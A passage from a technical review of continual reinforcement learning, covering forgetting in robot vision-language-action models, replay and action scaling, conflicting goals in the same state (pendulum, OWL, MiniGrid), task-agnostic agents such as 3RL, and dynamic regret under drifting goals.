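| EWC | Penalty on changes to important weights | 66.1 / 0.7 | 82.6 / 0.1 | 86.6 / 0.8 |
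| Expert replay | Imitation of stored demonstrations | 80.2 / 0.6 | 88.8 / 4.5 | 88.8 / −0.2 |
| Dark experience replay | Imitation of the old policy's stored outputs | 73.4 / 4.7 | 89.1 / 0.8 | 87.6 / 0.7 |
| Dynamic weight expansion | Separate LoRA weights for each task | 79.6 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 0.0 | 88.4 / 0.0 |
| SLCA | Slower training of pretrained layers | 69.9 / −0.6 | 84.1 / −1.6 | 86.9 / −1.3 |
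| RETAIN | Only half of each weight change kept | 66.0 / 2.9 | 76.6 / 0.8 | 86.2 / 1.6 |
| Joint training | All tasks at once | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Sequential fine-tuning had the highest final success of the seven methods that learned the tasks in order. Its lead over expert replay and separate LoRA weights was often only about a point, but it needed no stored data, task-specific weights or tuning. EWC again forgot little but also learned less. There was almost no forgetting to prevent, so restricting the weights slowed learning for little benefit.

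The success rate on the five untrained tasks also rose during sequential fine-tuning, from 51.5% to 57.1% in the spatial suite and from 19.6% to 25.4% in the object suite. Joint training still did slightly better on the trained tasks. In the three settings where this gap was largest, about 5 points, Hu and colleagues closed it by doubling the training on the weakest task, which required extra experience.

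The result held under other conditions. Forgetting stayed between −0.5 and 0.6 points when each task had its own camera angle, lighting or robot position, and between −0.3 and 1.6 points with three other task orders. Two other VLA models, tested on different benchmarks, also showed no forgetting on average, although one succeeded only 29.5% of the time at the end. Performance held up well over a sequence of 30 tasks from the three LIBERO suites.

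### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to a combination of on-policy reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA. They removed each in turn on the spatial suite.

| Version | Success before | Success after | Forgetting | Untrained tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 56.9% | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.9% | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
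| Without LoRA | 56.9% | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
| Small policy | 66.8% | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

All three versions did badly, but in different ways, judging by their average success on the first four tasks just after training on each. Final success and forgetting together give a range for this average. For supervised fine-tuning it was at least 91%, so the model learned the tasks very well and then lost them. Without LoRA it was between 41% and 50%, which is below the average before any training. For the small policy it was between 11% and 28%, far below its starting point. These last two versions failed at learning as well as at remembering, and the small policy's forgetting score is low partly because it had little success to lose.

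The version without LoRA otherwise used the same training settings, including the learning rate, which determines the size of each update. A rate that suits LoRA can be too high when all 7 billion weights can change, so a lower rate might have prevented much of the damage.

The small policy had 12 million weights, a different architecture and no pretraining beyond 30 demonstrations, so this comparison can't establish which of these differences caused it to fail.

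Supervised fine-tuning used 432 demonstrations and one group of settings. It learned each task more thoroughly than reinforcement learning did, which may explain some of the extra forgetting but is unlikely to explain the whole 78-point gap. Hu and colleagues did not try supervised training on the robot's own successful attempts, which would have shown whether the source of the data was responsible.

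### Three proposed explanations

The first explanation is that on-policy updates mostly reweight actions the policy already takes, as in language models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the versions without LoRA or a large model also used on-policy learning and still forgot. The vision-language models that Luo and colleagues trained with on-policy methods also forgot a lot.

The second explanation is that large models have spare dimensions. Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a random update to a large model should barely affect what it has already learned. The overlap is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights, but it is still only 0.0003 for the small policy's 12 million, so this argument cannot explain why the small policy failed. Real updates are also not random, and related tasks may change the same weights.

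Hu and colleagues therefore measured the overlap with a quantity they call Fisher energy:

$$E_F(g) = \frac{\sum_i f_i g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

Here $g_i$ is the new task's gradient for weight $i$, and $f_i$ is the weight's Fisher importance for the pretraining tasks, divided by the largest importance in the network. Suppose a network has two weights with importances 1 and 0. A gradient of (1, 1) has a Fisher energy of 0.5, while a gradient of (0.1, 1) has a Fisher energy of about 0.01 because it mostly changes the unimportant weight. The average Fisher energy was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small policy, which fits the explanation.

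Dividing by the largest importance makes the two figures hard to compare, though, because a single extreme weight in the large model could produce a low score. If one weight among millions has an importance of 100 and the others have 1, a gradient spread evenly across the weights scores about 0.01. If all have an importance of 1, the same gradient scores 1, although the ordinary weights matter just as much in both networks. Like EWC, the measure also uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix.

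The third explanation is that LoRA constrains the updates. Raising the rank from 32 to 512 increased forgetting only from 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the data do not fit the idea that a low rank protects old knowledge. At rank 512, the weight changes used about 303 independent directions per layer on average, close to the 325 of full fine-tuning, where forgetting reached 40.9 points.

Hu and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning spread its changes much less evenly, with very high-rank changes in some layers. But its changes were also about ten times larger in total, so their size could explain the damage just as well.

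LoRA did not prevent the models from learning. Hu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the rewards contained little information. An episode that ends in success or failure supplies at most one bit through its reward, so five tasks with 10,240 episodes each supply at most about 51,000 bits, which the roughly 100 million LoRA weights can easily store. A demonstration contains far more information because it specifies every movement.

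### Imitation with and without replay

Two other studies trained VLA models by imitation and seem to contradict each other. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, used LIBERO. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained real robot arms on tasks such as hanging up a cup and folding a T-shirt, and reported severe forgetting. Comparing the results with and without replay resolves most of the contradiction.

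| Study and test | Training | Forgetting without replay | Forgetting with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, spatial suite | Reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, spatial suite | Imitation | 78.7 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, π0, object suite | Imitation | 69.6 | −0.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, GR00T, object suite | Imitation | 75.2 | 0.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, one arm | Imitation | 81.0 | −1.5 |
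| Zhu and colleagues, two arms | Imitation | 68.6 | −1.9 |

The measures differ somewhat. Liu and colleagues average the loss over all later stages of training, and Zhu and colleagues give partial credit for unfinished tasks. But imitation caused severe forgetting in all three studies when the models had no old data, and replay almost eliminated it in both studies that tried it. Liu and colleagues use "resistance" in their title to describe results with replay. Zhu and colleagues write that real-world data cause more forgetting than simulated data, but the figures without replay are too similar to establish that.

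The imitation results also show that LoRA and pretraining are not always enough to prevent forgetting. Without replay, π0 and GR00T both forgot about 70 points or more, even though LoRA restricted how π0's language and action parts could change and GR00T's vision and language parts stayed frozen.

Pretraining made replay more effective. With 1,000 stored samples per task, about a fifth of the data, the two VLA models forgot almost nothing on average, while three small policies forgot 13 to 25 points. With 100 samples, on three of the suites, the VLA models forgot 12 and 18 points and the small policies forgot about 50. With ten samples, all of them forgot most of what they had learned.

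Liu and colleagues could partly separate the effects of model size and pretraining, which Hu and colleagues could not. Among versions of π0 trained from scratch with replay, forgetting fell from 11 points in the smallest to −5 in the largest. With the large replay buffer, a full-size version without pretraining forgot no more than the pretrained one, but it averaged 66% success, compared with 86% for the pretrained one.

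When Liu and colleagues retrained π0 on a task it had apparently forgotten, the model regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. By contrast, a small policy took longer to relearn a task than to learn it the first time in three of the four suites.

The remaining difference is between reinforcement learning and imitation, and it may depend on the tasks. The models that Hu and colleagues trained already succeeded on many attempts, while the real robots had to learn new skills from hundreds of demonstrations. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning without replay would protect a real robot from forgetting when new tasks require much larger changes.

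### How action scaling can erase a skill

Zhu and colleagues also object that the LIBERO tasks in the simulated studies resemble each other, and that a model's pretraining may have included data from popular benchmarks. They add that both groups calculated the scale of the robot's actions from all the tasks in advance, which a robot in use could not do.

A VLA model usually outputs numbers between about −1 and 1, which software scales into physical movements. If the recorded movements of a joint range from −0.1 to 0.1 radians, an output of 0.5 means 0.05 radians. If a new task widens the range to ±0.2, the same output means 0.1 radians. The robot would then perform an old task wrongly even if none of the model's weights had changed.

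In *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared five scaling methods on real robots, all with replay. Recalculating the scale after each task led to 22.7 points of forgetting on average. Keeping the first task's scale prevented forgetting, but the robot learned later tasks badly if the first one involved only small movements. With one arm, the final score was 97.2 in one task order and 45.7 in another. Setting the scale in advance from eight recordings of varied movements gave an average score of 95.3 with almost no forgetting. Zhu and colleagues had used the first task's scale, so their good replay results depended partly on a favorable task order.

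### Do the words matter?

A written instruction can prevent interference only if the policy uses it. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA model on LIBERO with the instructions hidden.

| Suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long-horizon | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, a model can nearly always identify the task from the scene alone. In the goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, and a model given no instructions does about as well as guessing. Hu and colleagues used only the first three suites in their LIBERO experiments. Their models could have retained most of those skills without remembering what the instructions meant, so the results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves the link between words and goals.

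Imitation learning can break the link between an instruction and the action it describes. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a model to put a bowl on a stove, and then to put it on a cabinet while replaying 100 stored frames from the first task. Before learning the second task, the model succeeded on the stove task in 43 of 50 trials in one run and 39 of 50 in another. Afterward, when told to use the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials. Chen and colleagues call this "instruction takeover". In a test on a real robot, an arm told to put an orange on a cutting board moved it toward a bowl, the destination taught later, in 12 of 20 trials.

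The stored frames covered too few situations. For the old instruction, the model's outputs changed 22 and 68 times as much on unstored frames as on stored frames from the same demonstrations.

Chen, Chen and colleagues addressed this by freezing a copy of the model before each new task. They gave the copy old instructions with images from the new task, and trained the model to match the copy's responses. Like kickstarting in NetHack, the method uses current observations, so it needs no additional old data. It raised OpenVLA-OFT's final success from 50.3% to 88.0% in the goal suite, and success on the real robot's cutting-board task from 20% to 95%. When they paired the images with the new instruction instead, another model did worse than with replay alone.

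Instructions also help only with changes that someone puts into words. If an owner says "put the bowl away" both before and after the bowl's place changes from the stove to the cabinet, the policy receives the same input under both goals and can learn about the change only from the reward.

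## Opposite goals in the same state

Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Same State, Different Task*, studied agents that receive the same observations under different goals. They point out that earlier experiments had mostly used a different environment for each task, such as a different Atari game, so the agent could tell from its observations which task to perform.

They first showed interference between such goals without reinforcement learning. Each image in their test contained two handwritten digits, one near the top left and one near the bottom right. The first task was to name the top digit and the second was to name the bottom one. A network with a single output layer lost the first task almost completely when it learned the second, even with EWC or Gradient Episodic Memory to protect it. A network with a separate output layer for each task did not have this problem.

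### How shared replay produces a compromise

Suppose a replay buffer holds many records of the same action in the same state. A share $p$ of them carry the reward $r_1$ from the first task, and the rest carry $r_2$ from the second. A network that cannot see the task must make one prediction $q$ for all of them. Its squared error, and the prediction that minimizes it, are

$$L(q) = p\,(r_1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,(r_2-q)^2$$

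$$\frac{dL}{dq} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$$

The best prediction is the weighted average of the two rewards. An agent also has to estimate future rewards, but both tasks have the same transitions. If $p$ is the same everywhere, the agent therefore learns the best policy for a third task whose reward is that weighted average.

Kessler and colleagues tested this with a simulated pendulum, where 0° is upright. One task rewarded the agent for holding the pendulum at +90°, and the other at −90°. The tasks alternated every 20,000 steps until the agent had trained on each three times. The agent used soft actor-critic with a replay buffer large enough to keep all its experience, so by the end half of the records came from each task. The agent learned to hold the pendulum at 0°, which is wrong for both tasks.

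In the standard pendulum task, the reward falls mainly with the square of the distance from the target angle. If the same rule applies to the two new targets, the average reward at angle $\theta$ between them is

$$-\frac{(\theta-90)^2+(\theta+90)^2}{2} = -(\theta^2+8100)$$

which is highest at $\theta = 0$. The penalty there is 8,100 under either goal. At +90° it is zero under one goal and 32,400 under the other, for an average of 16,200.

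Reserving part of each batch for new experience, as CLEAR does, would shift the compromise toward the current goal but not remove it. If half of the batch were new and the other half came from an evenly filled buffer, three-quarters of the data would come from the current goal. The best angle would then be $0.75 \times 90 - 0.25 \times 90 = 45$ degrees, which is still far from both targets.

### Separate heads and an empty buffer

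Kessler and colleagues propose a remedy called OWL, a loose acronym for "Continual RL Without Conflict". All tasks share the layers that extract features from the observation, but each task has its own output layer, or head. Two heads can assign opposite values to the same action in the same state, so the tasks don't have to share a compromise value.

OWL empties the replay buffer whenever the task changes, which prevents a head from training on another task's rewards. This also removes replay's protection against forgetting, so OWL instead uses an EWC penalty to limit changes to the shared layers and, if a task returns, to that task's head.

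In the pendulum experiment, OWL performed about as well as separate agents when it was given the task's identity during testing, and almost as well when it had to infer it.

### Choosing a head by its prediction errors

To work out the task, OWL treats the heads as options in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns about each one only by trying it. At step $t$, it picks head $i$ with probability

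$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_t(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_t(j)}}$$

where $\ell_t(i)$ is the head's score. All scores start at zero. The agent takes the action that the chosen head recommends, then measures that head's prediction error $G_t$. In the mazes described below, this is the squared difference between the return the head predicted and the reward received plus the head's discounted estimate of what will follow. The chosen head's score then changes to

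$$\ell_{t+1}(i) = \ell_t(i) + \frac{\eta}{p_t(i)\,G_t}$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The other scores stay the same. A smaller error produces a larger increase, and dividing by $p_t(i)$ compensates for heads that get fewer tries.

In this made-up example, the current task rewards −90° and $\eta$ is 0.5. The error is always 0.5 for the −90° head and 2 for the +90° head.

| Step | Head chosen | Error | Increase in its score | Probability of the −90° head afterward |
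|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 50% |
| 1 | +90° | 2 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 2 | −90° | 0.5 | 2.65 | 90% |
| 3 | −90° | 0.5 | 1.12 | 96% |

The wrong head's score rises at step 1 despite its poor prediction, because the formula can only raise a score. By step 3 the agent nearly always uses the correct head, but it still has a 4% chance of picking the wrong one (+90°) at step 4. If it did, dividing by that small probability would raise the wrong head's score by 6.8 and leave the correct head with a probability of only 3%. The agent might then use the wrong head for a long time.

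Kessler and colleagues cap $1/G_t$ at 50 in the pendulum experiment, which limits such jumps but does not rule them out. In their tests, the bandit still chose the right head most of the time on familiar tasks. For the pendulum, each head also predicted its own uncertainty, and the bandit worked much better when its feedback accounted for that uncertainty.

Prediction errors can identify a goal only where the goals give different rewards. If the corridor robot had one head for the shelf and another for the dock, both could predict rewards perfectly in the middle cells, where every step earns 0 under either goal. The shelf head would make its first error when the robot reached the shelf and received nothing.

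### Results on five mazes

The larger experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and earns a reward only at the goal. In the main set, each maze had one wall with one gap, in a different place each time, so two mazes could look identical at the start but require different routes. The mazes share a reward rule and differ only in layout, so they test conflicting actions for the same view, while the pendulum experiment directly tests conflicting rewards.

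Agents trained on five mazes in turn, for 750,000 steps each, and went through the sequence three times. The shared buffer held 4 million steps, slightly more than one full round. In a second set of mazes, two of the five had a door and a key. The table gives the median success rate over ten runs, with the range of the middle half of the results in parentheses.

| Method | Five wall mazes | Three wall mazes, two door mazes |
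|---|---|---|
| Shared replay, one head | 0.01 (0.00–0.61) | 0.00 (0.00–0.52) |
| OWL, infers the task | 0.59 (0.48–0.75) | 0.63 (0.45–0.79) |
| OWL, knows the task | 0.85 (0.72–0.97) | 0.60 (0.44–0.98) |
| OWL without EWC, knows the task | 0.45 (0.39–0.53) | 0.40 (0.30–0.48) |
| Full rehearsal, separate heads | 0.99 (0.97–0.99) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |

Results for shared replay varied widely around the median of 0.01. The learning curves show that the agent solved some mazes and never solved others, as one would expect from a single policy that suits only some layouts.

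Full rehearsal also replays old experience, but it keeps a separate buffer and head for each task and uses a quarter of its updates for tasks other than the current one. It scores almost perfectly, so replay can work very well on these mazes if the agent knows which task each record belongs to. However, the amount of stored experience grows with every task.

Forgetting somewhat reduced OWL's success on the wall mazes, since it scored 0.14 below full rehearsal even when it knew the task. Having to infer the task lowered its score by another 0.26. On the second set, OWL did about equally well whether or not it knew the task.

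Picking a head at random at every step also worked well. The bandit did better than random selection on the wall mazes (p = 0.06), a difference Kessler and colleagues call statistically significant although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The two methods did not differ significantly on the second set. Always using the head that predicted the highest return failed. Each head's prediction is only an estimate of the return if its own task applied.

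Random selection worked, which suggests that the mazes only partly conflicted. Kessler and colleagues note that every head predicts well close to the goal and can finish the route from there. Random selection would probably do much worse with the pendulum, where the two heads steer toward opposite sides.

They then tested the agents on 100 new mazes. OWL solved up to 40% of the new single-wall mazes, about four times as many as the agent with shared replay. But the bandit had no advantage over random selection here, because all the heads made large errors and its choices stayed close to random. The gain therefore came from having several policies to try, and is not evidence that OWL could identify the task.

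### What OWL has to be told

During training, OWL must be told when the task changes and which task is current so that it can empty the buffer at the right moment and train the right head. Kessler and colleagues leave detecting task changes during training to future work.

It also needs a separate head for each task, even when two goals differ only slightly. Each head is small, but their number grows without limit.

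Prediction errors are not always comparable across tasks. If rewards are rare in one task and frequent in another, the first task's head may have smaller errors simply because most of the rewards it predicts are zero. The bandit would then choose that head too often. Errors can also grow as an agent improves, because it earns higher returns. Kessler and colleagues chose tasks with errors of similar size and acknowledge that more varied tasks may need a different signal.

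The bandit also needs rewards during testing. A robot in somebody's home may have no reward signal after training, so the bandit would have no errors to compare.

### Later tests with changed rewards

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) later measured the compromise directly in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. They trained a simulated arm to reach one of two targets, with rewards of 4 for the first and 2 for the second. They then cut the first reward to 1, so the arm should have switched to the second target. After the change, they trained the agent only near the first target but tested it from everywhere.

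The agent was DreamerV2, which learns a model of its world, including the rewards, and plans with that model. With a large buffer, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the first target, the midpoint between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1. The second target's reward was only 2, so the first target still looked better. If a share $p$ of the records for the first target are old, the averaged prediction is $4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p$, which is above 2 as long as $p$ is more than a third.

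With a small buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted 1 for the first target but forgot the reward for the second. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* had reported the same dilemma in 2022. Keeping the old buffer led the agent to overestimate the changed reward, and clearing the buffer made it forget the unchanged one. An agent that kept its buffer still did poorly even after it could train in the whole space again.

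Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues solved the problem with the buffer mentioned earlier, which discards the oldest records close to each new one. It brought performance close to the best possible. In a task with a car on a hill, it needed only about 30,000 records, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and still failed. The agent had to do well only on the current task, so these tests did not cover cases where an old reward returns.

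*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied changes in how the environment responds to actions. It found that, for the same change, it can be better to discard old records if the change is permanent and to keep them if the old conditions return. The size of a change is therefore not enough to decide which records to delete. The same should be true when rewards change.

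An agent trained on conflicting rewards may pursue one goal at a time instead of learning a policy halfway between them. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained DreamerV2 for a million steps in a four-room maze, then for another million with the goal moved. In three of four runs, the agent only ever solved one of the two tasks. In the fourth, it switched back and forth between them.

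The maze result probably differs from the pendulum result because the rewards have different shapes. The pendulum agent earned partial credit for being close to its target, so the average reward was highest between the two targets. The maze agent earned a reward only at the goal. Averaging two such rewards makes each goal worth half as much and gives nothing for stopping between them, so the best fixed policy heads for one goal and ignores the other.

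Training the model to predict rewards more accurately may not help. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) describes an earlier Dreamer-type agent that controlled a simulated running robot while the reward changed between episodes. Giving reward prediction more weight made the agent's model of its observations worse and lowered its performance. The paper suggests that the agent's internal representation did not separate the tasks.

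### Missing information rather than lost memory

A test of forgetting would record a large loss for the pendulum agent, since it did badly on a task it had started to learn. But its buffer still contained every record from both tasks. A larger network or a longer memory would not have helped, because the agent observes only the pendulum's position and speed, which do not indicate which side earns the reward and so do not fully specify the task.

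The missing information could come from a label, a written instruction or the rewards the agent has recently received, if its policy can use them. Someone who knows the current goal could also recalculate the stored rewards to match it. With any of these changes, replay could protect old skills again.

*Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows the importance of this information for robots that learn by imitation. A robot arm learned to open three jars of the same shape. One lid turned counterclockwise, one turned clockwise, and one lifted straight off. The scenes were nearly identical despite requiring conflicting movements, but the jars' labels and lid textures differed, and the arm's camera could always see at least one of these.

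In this setting, the old records that conflicted most with the new task were the most valuable to replay. Du and colleagues identified them by looking for old observations that the robot's network represented much like new ones, although the new task required a different action. In simulated tasks, removing the top 10% of these records before filling the buffer increased forgetting more than 4.5 times. Reserving a tenth of a small buffer for them cut forgetting by 63% on the pairs of tasks that conflicted most. Replaying old and new records together taught the network to detect the detail that distinguishes them. The pendulum agent's observations contained no such detail, so the same kind of replay could only teach it an average.

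Replaying old examples more often does not always help, even when the input identifies the goal. Chen and colleagues doubled the number of old samples in each update from four to eight, but their robot still put the bowl on the cabinet when told to use the stove. The extra samples came from the same 100 stored frames.

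## Goal changes that are not announced

The pendulum agent could not see which side earned the reward, but one reward and the pendulum's angle were enough to identify the target. At an angle of 10°, for example, the reward is −6,400 if the target is +90° and −10,000 if it is −90°. The agent could not use this information because its policy depended only on the pendulum's current position and speed.

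A task-agnostic agent receives no information about which task it faces or when the task changes. Pan and colleagues point out that most methods for continual reinforcement learning instead assume clear boundaries between tasks. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the limited progress on task-agnostic learning mainly to the difficulty of recognizing a change. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues avoided this difficulty by telling their agents about every change, because the results would otherwise have depended on how well a separate mechanism identified the tasks.

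### The goal as a hidden part of the state

As Khetarpal and colleagues showed, researchers can treat a changing goal as a hidden part of the state. Write $s^o$ for the observed part and $s^h$ for the hidden part. In a hidden-mode MDP, the two parts change according to

$$p(s^h_{t+1}|s^h_t)\;p(s^o_{t+1}|s^h_{t+1},s^o_t,a_t)$$

The first factor does not depend on the agent's action, so the agent cannot influence the hidden part. For the corridor robot, $s^o$ is the cell and $s^h$ is the current goal, which affects only the reward.

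A problem is partially observable when the agent's current observation leaves out relevant information. The best policy then generally depends on the history of observations, actions and rewards. *Forager* (2026) applies this description to a common experiment in which the reward function switches periodically and the agent is told neither the schedule nor the set of possible rewards.

How an agent can detect a change depends on what changed. Cossu and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives a reward of 10 for touching a certain object. If a new object with a different shape or color appears, the robot's observations change. If touching the old object starts to bring punishment, only the reward changes. A detector that compares old and new observations can catch the new object but will miss the punishment. To catch the punishment, Cossu and colleagues recommend detectors that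 track prediction errors.

### Combining replay with a recurrent network

Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, gave the agent a memory of recent events. Their method, replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning (3RL), adds a recurrent network to soft actor-critic. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a summary as it goes:

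$$z_t = \mathrm{RNN}\big((s_{t-h},a_{t-h},r_{t-h}),\dots,(s_{t-1},a_{t-1},r_{t-1})\big)$$

In the robot experiments, the history covered $h = 15$ steps and the summary $z_t$ consisted of 30 numbers. The policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ and the critic $Q(s,a,z)$ each receive a summary from their own recurrent network as an extra input. These networks learn whatever summary helps to choose actions and predict returns. This can include information about which task the agent faces, although the networks are not trained to identify it.

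The summary also changes the effect of replay. 3RL replays short sequences, so a record from the pendulum's +90° period would come with other rewards from that period. This history would indicate which goal the rewards belong to, so the old rewards would no longer be misleading. The critic could then predict different returns for the same angle under different histories instead of averaging them.

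When the goal changes, an agent of this kind can change its behavior without changing its weights, because the new rewards change $z$. In-context reinforcement learning relies entirely on this kind of adaptation. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose weights stay fixed during use and which adapts only through a growing record of states, actions and rewards. That description assumes one unknown task. If the goal changed partway through, the record would contain outdated rewards, and the agent would have to work out which part still applied.

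3RL's training was not fully task-agnostic in some experiments. These reserved at least 20% of the updates for the current task by keeping its data in a separate buffer, which requires knowing when the task changes. Caccia and colleagues suggest that favoring recent data would have a similar effect without that knowledge.

### Results with and without task labels

The first benchmark changes only the reward. The agent moves through a space with up to 32 dimensions, and each task $\tau$ has its own reward function:

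$$r(s,\tau) = s^\top A_\tau s + b_\tau^\top s + c_\tau$$

Each function describes a hill with a single peak. The peaks are equally high but in different places, and the agent's movements work the same way in every task. Caccia and colleagues ran more than 80,000 experiments with 2 to 256 tasks and randomly chosen settings.

On average across the middle half of runs, ranked by performance, 3RL did better than ordinary replay, with or without task labels, when training was short or the space had many dimensions. Its advantage did not depend on the number of tasks. Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did not improve performance. But no method had a clear lead among the best 10% of runs, so the recurrent network mainly made good performance less dependent on the choice of settings.

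The second benchmark used simulated robot arms and two task sequences. CW10 had the ten tasks from *Continual World*, with a million steps each, and MW20 had 20 tasks, with 500,000 steps each. 3RL had the highest average success on both, beating agents that received a task number as input and agents with a separate output layer for each task. On MW20, it also matched a version of itself that trained on all the tasks at once, while the other replay methods fell well short of their jointly trained versions.

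Surprisingly, an agent without task labels could beat agents with them. Caccia and colleagues suggest that an agent with labels may memorize a separate solution for each task, while one without them has to learn how to adapt. Similar tasks also produce similar histories, but a label such as "task 7" contains no information about how that task resembles task 3.

The robot results are less impressive than their ranking makes them look. The agents trained in sequence learned only four of the ten CW10 tasks, and separate agents for each task did better overall. Joint training was also a weak baseline on these tasks. It had done far worse than PackNet in *Continual World*, and the comparison did not include PackNet. Caccia and colleagues used a newer version of the simulator, with different rewards and observations containing three times as many numbers, so their scores are not comparable with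 the earlier ones. They also concede that the tasks are fairly easy to tell apart.

### Why did the recurrent network help?

In the first version of the paper, Caccia and colleagues give three possible explanations. One is that a recurrent network learns each task better. They rejected this explanation because adding the recurrent network lowered performance by 8.2% on average when they trained a separate agent on each CW10 task.

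The weights of 3RL moved about as much as those of other replay agents, and the movement increased over training and jumped whenever a new task arrived. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the recurrent network prevents forgetting by keeping the weights more stable, as elastic weight consolidation does.

They favor the third explanation, that the network relates new tasks to old ones. Suppose an agent learns to grasp a door handle, then to open a door, and then to close one. Opening and closing both start with the grasp it already knows, but opening then requires a pull and closing requires a push, so the agent benefits if it can tell from its recent history which movement the task needs.

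Several results fit this account. On the CW10 tasks that the continual learners managed to learn, except the first, 3RL learned faster than agents trained from scratch, even though it spent most of its updates on old tasks. Its gradients, the weight changes computed from different training examples, also conflicted less. Across methods, success was lower when gradients conflicted more (a correlation of −0.75) and when value estimates were less stable (−0.81).

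These correlations do not establish the cause, as Caccia and colleagues acknowledge. They measured disagreement by the variance of the gradients, which also rises when all the gradients are large. Unstable value estimates could therefore produce both the high variance and the low success.

3RL's memory is also short. Its recurrent network received only the last 15 steps, while each robot task lasted at least half a million. It could use these 15 steps to recognize the current task, but anything older had to be stored in its weights. In a longer version of the corridor, where every middle cell earns 0 under either goal, a robot that found the shelf empty would lose that evidence after walking 15 steps toward the dock.

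*SPIRE* (2026) tested whether an agent can recognize a situation that returns much later. Its controller went through four situations in the order A, B, X, C, A, with no signal when they changed. It assigned each situation to its own internal context and recovered the original context for 98.3% of the final A period. The tests included changes in both goals and dynamics, so this figure is not specific to goal changes.

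### Measuring performance when the goal drifts

A goal can also change so gradually that there is no moment of change to detect. The usual measure of performance is then dynamic regret. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments*, define it over $K$ episodes as

$$\text{D-Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V_k^{*} - V_k^{\pi_k}\right)$$

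Here $V_k^{\pi_k}$ is the average return of the agent's policy under the rewards of episode $k$, and $V_k^*$ is that of the best policy for the same episode. Static regret compares the agent with the single policy that does best over all the episodes. Suppose the corridor robot can visit only one end per episode, and only the shelf earns 1 for the first 50 episodes, then only the dock earns 1 for the next 50. Ignoring discounting, a robot that always goes to the shelf collects 50, as much as any fixed policy could, so its static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 50 because the best choice in every episode would collect 100 in total.

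How low the dynamic regret can be depends on how much the world changes. The variation budget for rewards adds up the largest change in any state and action from each episode to the next:

$$B_r = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max_{s,a}\left|r_{k+1}(s,a)-r_k(s,a)\right|$$

The budget is 1 whether the reward moves from the shelf to the dock all at once or in ten steps of 0.1. Twenty complete switches give a budget of 20.

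The size of a reward change does not reliably indicate how much the agent must change. If the robot starts in cell 3 and the dock's reward rises from 0.99 to 1.01 while the shelf's stays at 1, the budget is only 0.02, but the best direction reverses. Doubling both rewards requires a much larger budget but leaves the best policy unchanged. Fei and colleagues therefore measure how much the best policy changes.

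One algorithm by Fei and colleagues discards its policy and starts again at regular intervals, so old rewards don't influence it for too long. They also describe earlier algorithms with restarts whose regret over $T$ steps grows at most in proportion to $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, apart from slowly growing factors, where $B$ measures changes in both rewards and transitions. The bound on average regret per step is therefore proportional to $(B/T)^{1/3}$, so it halves if the environment changes at an eighth of the speed.

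Their guarantees require the agent to learn the whole reward function after each episode, including the rewards in places it did not visit. The corridor robot would not have that much information.

### A goal that moves while the agent trains

Outside a simulator, the goal can keep moving while the agent updates its policy. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a moving box. The agent receives a reward of 6 for each step inside the box and −0.5 for each step outside it. The box travels around a circle once every 2,500 episodes, so it moves by its own width about every 22 episodes.

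Suppose the agent has ten seconds and each policy update takes one second. It can observe the world ten times, with one update after each observation. This gives it a good estimate of where the box will be next, but one update may be too few to learn how to get there. Alternatively, it can observe the world four times, at seconds 1, 4, 7 and 10, with three updates each time. It then learns a nearly optimal route, but possibly to the wrong place, because it has less data and has to predict further ahead.

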